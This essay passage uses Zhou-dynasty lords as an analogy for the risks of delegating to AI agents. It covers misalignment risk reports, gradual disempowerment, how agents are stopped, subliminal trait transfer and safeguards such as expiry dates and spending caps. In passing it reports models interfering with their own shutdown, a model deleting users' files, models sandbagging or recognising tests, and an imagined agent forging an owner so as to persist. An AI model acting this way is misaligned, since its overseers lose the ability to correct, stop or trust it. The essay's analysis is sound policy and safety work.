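A company can assess its own models in much more detail than outsiders can, but it also has an incentive to conclude that they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the damage if some of these claims were wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

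Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low for its models as of July. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to safeguards or to training that gave the models good aims. They thought Anthropic's report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

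Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

METR's reason for its verdict matters more to premise 2 than the verdict itself. The founders of Lu and Wey were also safe delegates partly because they were weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one in a thousand chance of attempting something catastrophic, and that such an attempt succeeds 1% of the time. If better models raise the success rate to 20%, the risk rises twentyfold even though the agents' inclinations have not changed. An assurance based on limited ability therefore needs to be renewed with every important model, while one based on good aims or strong controls might last longer.

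### Modest losses and lost thrones

Economists have a reason to doubt that such risks grow with ability. In their models, a delegate who knows more than the principal can usually keep some extra benefit, such as higher pay or easier work, but this "agency rent" is typically modest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. Robin Hanson objected that this would require delegation to fail far more badly than the economic literature suggests, and cited his example of child monarchs.

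Armstrong used his list of deposed child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* to argue that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals that punish the worst abuses. He did not claim to know whether future institutions could restrain powerful AI agents. A commenter added that Hanson had answered a question about averages, when the worry is whether at least one powerful system turns dangerous. For example, the average run in OpenAI's record did no harm, but there were so many runs that one ended in a government's data portal.

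Carlier and Davidson found that the models give no general estimate of how large rents will be, because the results depend on the details of each task. But rents should rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and fall when a principal can choose among many similar delegates. Since AI systems are easy to copy, competition might keep their rents low. The models provide very little information about a principal who does not know that a harmful action is possible. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said it would be easy to write down a model in which such a principal accidentally pays for the harm. That result would follow directly from the assumption, so it could not show how likely the accident is.

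Christiano accepted that the rents might be ordinary, but he thought the damage would come later, once the delegates had used them to build up more influence than humans have. Humans could be richer than before and still have much less say over the future.

A hypothetical example shows how the two men could both be right. A principal has assets of 100, which grow by 1% a year, and a delegate keeps a rent of 1 each year. If the delegate spends the rent, the arrangement costs the principal at most 1% of assets a year and can continue indefinitely. If the delegate saves the same small rent and earns 5% on it, the savings reach 66 after 30 years, when the principal has 135, and exceed the principal's assets in year 45.

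The Zhou record fits Christiano's account better than Hanson's. The king lost little in any one year when a lord kept most of his harvest, and without lords he might not have held the east at all. But the lord's family could turn what it saved into cleared land, walls and trained men. Carlier and Davidson note that an AI system switched off after each task could not easily accumulate rents from one task to the next. This is one of the best reasons to think today's agents are unlike lords, but it weakens as agents keep memories, accounts and standing access.

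The Zhou evidence also fits Armstrong's argument, since no court stood above the king and his lords. But he mentioned rivals as well as institutions, and the Zhou had plenty of rival lords. For centuries they stopped one another from taking the throne, but the king did not regain his real authority. Some people hope that competing AI systems will keep one another in check, but that competition might likewise stop any one system from taking over without preserving human authority.

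The Zhou case is less helpful on the question of ignorance, because every king knew that his lords had armies, but it is relevant to competition among delegates. The king could not replace the ruling house of Qi with a better candidate, because the heir already held the land. A ruler who governed through counties could appoint someone else, and a company can often switch to another AI agent if it has not come to depend on the first.

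### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. It starts from the view that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people influence beyond what the law granted them.

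If AI systems become better and cheaper at most of this work, each firm has a reason to replace staff with them and may lose to competitors if it refuses. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. People then contribute less, so their threats to strike, emigrate or withhold taxes matter less. These losses of influence can also reinforce one another. A company that earns its money with few employees can spend some of it lobbying for rules that suit it, and a government that taxes such companies has less need to please its voters.

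A Zhou lord kept coming to court while he needed the royal armies, and his family became less obedient once they no longer needed those armies. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, ordinary people are in the king's position, and the institutions that used to need them are in the lord's. The AI agents may perfectly obey the firms and governments that run them. People can therefore lose power even if Premise 3 is false of every agent and its immediate principal, because the institutions' interests diverge from ordinary people's.

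One objection is that people would still own the companies and vote, and could ask their own AI advisers to warn them and protect their interests. Loyal advisers would help, but one may correctly tell a shareholder that replacing the staff will raise her income, and every other shareholder may hear the same. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that answers of this sort tend to move the hard part of the problem elsewhere, for example by leaving it to future AI systems. The complaint is fair where nobody explains how the advisers would overcome competition, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. People have used laws to restrain competition before, for instance on child labour.

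Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlier and Davidson cite, raised a historical objection to Christiano's version of the worry. He argued that societies have relied more and more on crude measures of success since the industrial revolution, and life has generally improved. But throughout that period firms and states still needed very large numbers of people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. The past two centuries of progress are therefore weak evidence about what would happen without it.

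The argument is weakest where it claims that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate a great deal to AI might still keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The Zhou king kept the right to decide until the end, but he had lost the ability to replace a lord centuries earlier, when he could no longer raise a large enough army. The owner of an AI agent that runs a payroll or a power grid would be in the same position if they could still order it to stop but had nobody else to do the work.

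## Where AI agents differ from Zhou lords

King Xuan had to send an army to remove the ruler of Lu. A company can usually remove an AI agent by cancelling its passwords and access keys, stopping the program or switching to another model. A few models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but a bank can cancel a payment card without the agent's cooperation. This ease of removal is the most important difference between the two cases, because premise 4 is true only if the grant is too hard to take back.

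Agency law, which governs people who act for others, also favours the principal. Kolt explains that a principal can end the relationship by revoking the delegate's authority. It can also end without an order if circumstances change so much that the delegate should realise the principal would no longer agree to it.

Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the power to dismiss human delegates influences them even before it is used, because people who want to keep their positions try to do what the principal wants. An AI agent normally has no such wish, so dismissal stops it, but the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. Designers could try to make agents value money or freedom so that penalties would work, but Kolt warns that this would give them reasons to compete with their principals or resist shutdown. The Zhou lords were easy to threaten because they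 were attached to their lands, but that attachment also made them hard to remove.

Stopping an agent also requires a control that works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed public information about 30 prominent agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four agents that can run on their own, including IBM's watsonx and Alibaba's MobileAgent. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a manager may put up with one bad agent to keep the useful ones running. The researchers did not test the products, and some may have had undocumented controls.

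### When stopping an agent costs too much

The principal may depend on the agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues describe how the "paradox of automation" can cause this. AI agents take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases. Without routine practice, people gradually lose the skill those cases require.

Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a firm $10,000 a month, and each month without the agent's work would cost it $50,000. Eliminating the mistakes would save $120,000 over a year. If former staff could take over within a month, the firm should dismiss the agent. If new staff would need six months to learn the job, dismissal would cost $300,000 and the firm should keep the agent. Premise 4 can therefore become true even though the agent has not changed.

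Competition can have the same effect. A firm that stops using its agents may lose customers to rivals that keep using theirs, so it carries on, though it would gladly stop if everyone else did. A law that applied to all the firms could remove this obstacle, whereas no law could have disarmed the lord of Zheng.

A principal may also lack control of the computers an agent runs on. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the numbers that make the model work. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. A user can cancel the access she gave an agent, but that may not stop the agent or any helpers it has started elsewhere. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents could become like space junk, still in orbit after everyone has forgotten who launched them.

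### Agents whose principal has died

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a speculative paper about an agent that keeps running after its owner's death. Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard from 2035, then used conversations with language models to develop attacks on it and defences against those attacks.

AI agents can already hold digital wallets on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independent computers so that no single operator can alter it or shut it down. They can earn money by trading and buy computing power from a decentralised network. Special hardware can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot read them. On Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents.

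Such an agent would have a fully independent base. It would keep running even if its owner died, lost the keys or belonged to an organisation that fell apart. If its money ran out, it would freeze, but anyone could revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. Nobody would correct its mistakes, and the market would reward whatever behaviour kept it funded.

The imagined standard would require every agent of this kind to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir did not come forward, verified people would vote for a new steward. The Zhou kings had trouble with their delegates' heirs, while the danger with these agents is that the owner has no heir.

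Hu and Fangting then show how their own proposal fails. Criminals bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and her agents pass to a thief. Stronger checks also give an agent more reason to forge an identity. Later, one invents a human owner, pays people to pass the identity checks on that owner's behalf, and in effect inherits itself.

The paper documents no agent that outlived its owner and then caused harm. Even an agent on a blockchain would need trading partners, and Hu and Fangting accept that websites could refuse to deal with it and currency issuers could freeze its funds. Most agents are much easier to stop, because they run on a company's servers and somebody has to keep paying for them.

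### Successors and inherited traits

A lord's family could hold the same state for centuries, but developers often replace a model within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded it the same year. Rapid replacement makes it easier to remove a bad delegate, but the next model may inherit the old one's permissions.

The next model may also resemble the last. AI systems already help with the research that produces their successors, and developers train new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

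The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that models passed on the trait even after the researchers removed references to it. A developer who screens training data for bad content could therefore miss it. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged that they did not know how the transfer works and that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits.

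Later experiments broadly support the finding but differ on its extent. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that it varied by trait, task and model. In June, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model.

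*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found in October that transfer does not require LoRA. It also found that the two models can differ in starting point, size or design, although the original experiments had suggested they might need to match. This makes the effect more relevant to succession, because a new generation of models often differs from the previous one in size and design. But these experiments used base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants.

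A trait that passes from one model to the next may still fade over several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each of seven traits usually weakened or held steady over repeated training rounds. If a trait kept 80% of its strength each round, about a third would remain after five. Good traits could fade too, so a developer who has made one model honest should not assume that its successor will be honest.

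None of this requires a model to have the goal of producing a successor. The developer also chooses the training data and can test the new model before releasing it, while a Zhou king usually had to accept the eldest son as heir.

### Copies instead of rivals

The lords of Qi, Jin and Chu were rivals, and their rivalry helped keep the king on his throne. AI agents that work for different people may be copies of the same model. The Index found that most makers of agents relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, apart from the leading American developers and the Chinese companies, which run their own models. Tomašev and colleagues warn that depending on a few models creates a single point of failure.

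Suppose that in a crisis each of five rival lords has an independent 10% chance of turning on the king. The chance that at least one does so is 41%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.001%. If the five delegates were instead copies of one AI model that always responded alike, with the same 10% chance of turning, all five would turn together 10% of the time. Their principal would be betrayed less often, but would have no loyal delegate left when it happened.

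Real copies are less uniform than this, because they have different instructions, memories and tasks. Agents can also act alike without working together, and a thousand that misread the same instruction can do a great deal of damage. Kolt also cites research on deliberate coordination, including how competing sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high.

Similarity has one advantage for the principal. If a tester finds a fault in one copy, the others probably have it too, and the developer can often correct them all at once. A king who discovered that the lord of Qi was disloyal learned little about the lord of Jin's loyalty.

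### Testing before appointment

Before giving a model real power, a developer can put it through thousands of invented situations in which it appears to have power, offer it chances to steal or disobey, and restart from the same point each time. This addresses the difficulty that loyal and ambitious lords behaved alike while they were weak. A Zhou king could not run such a test on his brother before giving him land.

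The answer depends on how good the tests are. If a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that real work resembles the trials, but Tomašev and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being tested or deliberately performed below their ability. A prince could likewise behave better at court than he would elsewhere.

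Customers often cannot see the results of whatever tests took place. According to the Index, the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had safety documents that covered the whole agent, not just the model inside it. This matters because an agent's tools and permissions largely determine how much harm a mistake can do.

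### Months instead of generations

In the earlier invented example of a king and a growing lord, the king had 80 years to act. If each year were a week, he would lose his threefold advantage in about a year and a half, and the lord would match him in under three years. Nobody has shown that AI agents are growing stronger that fast, but their abilities change faster than most institutions can revise their rules.

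Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people may be unable to interfere with a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable". Wiener argued that if we use such a machine, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and how well people can understand, restrain and interrupt them. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, and a growing gap does not prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

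Speed can also help the principal correct a mistake. The kings who made the early grants were long dead when Qi and Jin became dangerous. A manager who gives an agent too much access may see the consequences while she still has her job and remembers why she did it. She can then correct the mistake if the early failures are visible and small enough to survive.

### Followers, recognition and software interfaces

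A lord needed people to farm, fight and keep records for him, and they could desert. Duan lost the city of Jing because its inhabitants turned on him. An AI agent can start more copies of itself without persuading anyone to follow it, so the threat of desertion restrains it much less. Some restraint remains because people still run the data centres and power stations, and agents often have to hire people for physical work.

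Lords also wanted the king's recognition, but an AI agent needs other people's computer systems to accept its requests. Desai and Riedl argue that this controls an agent more firmly than law controls a human delegate. An application programming interface, or API, specifies which requests a program accepts from other programs and in what form. An online shop's API can refuse an order that lacks a valid account or payment, so an agent told to buy blueberries at a certain price can't do so unless the shop accepts the order.

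This argument is strong where agents can reach a service only through an API, but browser agents can use the same web pages as people. The Index lists six agents that deliberately look like ordinary browser traffic, and the maker of one agent, Browser Use, advertises its ability to get past systems designed to block bots. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet because the browser agent did not identify itself.

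An interface also cannot determine what the principal would have wanted. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning and chooses a $150 courier, although the post would have cost $75. The test in agency law is whether he could reasonably believe he had authority to do this, and given the urgency he probably could. An API would accept either choice. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train models to follow something like a human delegate's duty of loyalty, which requires putting the principal's interests first.

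Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt mainly about how well existing tools can control AI agents. Kolt thinks traditional incentives, monitoring and penalties transfer badly to AI agents, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl think existing commercial software, combined with better training of models, can provide much of the control needed. Their case is convincing for shopping, where banks and platforms have dealt with fraud and refunds for decades, but less so for an agent that controls a company's own files, where no outside seller has to approve what it does.

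### County official, hereditary lord or chancellor

The best historical comparison depends on what a delegate controls. Three cases show the range.

| | Coding assistant with narrow access | Agent with its own budget and no expiry date | AI company with public functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The user's account | A grant, and perhaps its own earnings | Its customers and investors |
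| Who can end the grant | The user | The owner, if she controls the account | The government, through law or contract |
| Who chooses the successor | The developer and the user | Whoever updates the agent | The company |
| Closest historical delegate | County official | Between an official and a lord | Hereditary lord |

A coding assistant that can edit one project resembles a county official because it works with resources that belong to someone else and has no right to keep its post. It can also gain some of a chancellor's influence if a programmer approves code she no longer understands. The assistant then has real authority over the result, even though she can stop using it at any time. Restricting its access to one project limits the damage it can do but does not help her understand the code.

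The agent with its own budget is harder to classify, because who controls the money matters more than the missing expiry date. If the money is in an ordinary bank account, the owner can freeze it, so the agent is still an official with an unusually long appointment. Such appointments can be dangerous, as the Tang governors began as officials and became nearly independent once they controlled taxes and troops. If the agent earns enough to cover its costs and alone holds the keys to its wallet, it has most of what made a lord hard to remove.

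A company that runs a government's benefit payments, for example, has its own income and staff, and it chooses which model will do the work next year. Like a ruling family, it can outlive everyone who signed the original agreement. It may also have a chancellor's power over information if officials see only the cases and summaries that its software selects. A government could cancel the contract and have no other way to make the next payments.

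### The companies as lords

A critic could object that the companies, not the software, correspond to the Zhou lords. An AI agent usually keeps nothing when a user dismisses it, but its developer keeps the model, the revenue and perhaps the user's data. Kolt notes that commercial developers build the most advanced agents, so even an agent without self-interest may not be loyal to its user. For example, it might use her confidential information to train new models she did not ask for.

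The objection is largely right about the relationship between users and developers. But a user never granted the company its power, and she can withdraw only her own small share of its income. A government's position also differs from the Zhou king's. Most AI companies grew without a public grant, so they are closer to the southern rulers whose existing power the king merely recognised. Premise 1 becomes true of them when a government gives them work, data or authority they did not have before.

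Unlike the king, governments have courts, police and the power to tax, and they can prohibit a company from doing something without conquering it. Competition may also help. Nine of the agents in the Index let customers choose among models from several developers, which makes any one developer easier to replace. Others offer no such choice. HubSpot's Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so a customer who wants another developer's model has to replace Breeze too.

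Even if we treat the companies as the lords, the question about the software remains, because a company is also the principal of its own agents. The Zhou lords took power from the king and later lost it to their ministers. A company could likewise gain influence over its customers while losing control of the systems that do its work.

### What the Zhou remedies suggest for AI agents

Later Chinese rulers found ways to make grants less dangerous, and several of these methods resemble recent proposals for AI. The proposals did not come from Chinese history, so the parallels below are inferences.

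Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard. A Zhou lordship continued unless someone took it away, whereas a county was only on loan. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but would grant access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. Suppose a firm issues 20 access keys a month and forgets to cancel one in ten. After a year, 24 forgotten keys still work. If every key expired after 30 days, only about two would. An expiry date would also stop many agents whose owners had died, since nobody would renew their access.

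The Zhou rule on city walls limited each city separately, so a noble could collect several. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of each transaction for agents that have not yet earned trust, which has a similar weakness. With a $100 cap, an agent that makes 50 purchases a day can still spend $5,000. A daily cap would limit the total.

The total should also cover any helpers the agent uses. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a helper needs for its part of the job. But if an agent with $1,000 gives five helpers separate permission to spend $1,000 each, the group can spend $5,000. The Han court avoided this problem by dividing each prince's kingdom among his sons, so their shares could not add up to more than the original kingdom. The $1,000 can be divided among the helpers in the same way.

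Kolt explains that under agency law, a delegate generally may not appoint another delegate unless he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. The Zhou had no such rule, so lords gave land and troops to ministers, and nobody needed the king's permission to delegate further. For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate permission that determines which powers an agent may pass on, with an outside check where the agent cannot judge whether a helper is trustworthy.

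Li Si wanted to give the emperor's sons an income but no command, and a county official commanded troops that the ruler paid. For AI agents, the equivalent is to let one system decide what to buy while another person or system controls the payment. Amazon already separates the two in its marketplace, where outside sellers receive the money without seeing the buyer's card details. The separation fails if the same agent can persuade or reprogram whoever controls the payment.

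The last remedy is to prevent automatic succession. When a developer replaces a model, the new one could start with narrow permissions and receive its predecessor's wider ones after passing new tests. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to keep its access only while it meets the required standard of trust, and to lose it automatically if its record suddenly worsens or a monitor detects something suspicious. But a new model released under an old product name might inherit its predecessor's good record. Emperor Dezong's refusal to let a governor's son inherit his father's post led to a war, whereas a company can deny a new model access by withholding a key.

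### The cost of keeping limits

These limits make agents slower and less useful. If an agent could finish a 40-step job in 20 minutes but had to wait ten minutes for a person to approve each step, the job would take seven hours. Kolt recognises that a principal who controls everything a delegate does loses much of the benefit of delegating. People also answer frequent approval requests less carefully, as the Claude Code experiment showed.

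Among these remedies, an expiry date or a spending limit has almost no effect on the work until the agent reaches it, while step-by-step approval slows every job. Tomašev and colleagues would leave simple, low-risk tasks out of their system because the checks could cost more than the work is worth. For important tasks, they accept extra delay and expense in exchange for reliability. They also worry that only wealthier users could afford safe delegation, and that competitors would skip the checks to offer faster service. They therefore want some checks to be compulsory for work such as financial transactions and health data.

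The rulers of Jin and Chu were more likely to grant fiefs near strong enemies, which Chen attributes to lords fighting harder for revenue they kept. A firm may likewise face the most pressure to drop limits on its AI agents when it fears a strong competitor, although applying Chen's evidence to AI is an inference. But more freedom gives an agent no reason to work harder if it does not keep what it earns, so the firm gains only from interrupting it less often.

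The explanation applies better to AI companies, which do keep their revenue. A government that feared a foreign rival might offer a company long contracts and few conditions in return for its best work. The government would give up control when it most needed the company's help, and might find the conditions hard to restore once the danger had passed.
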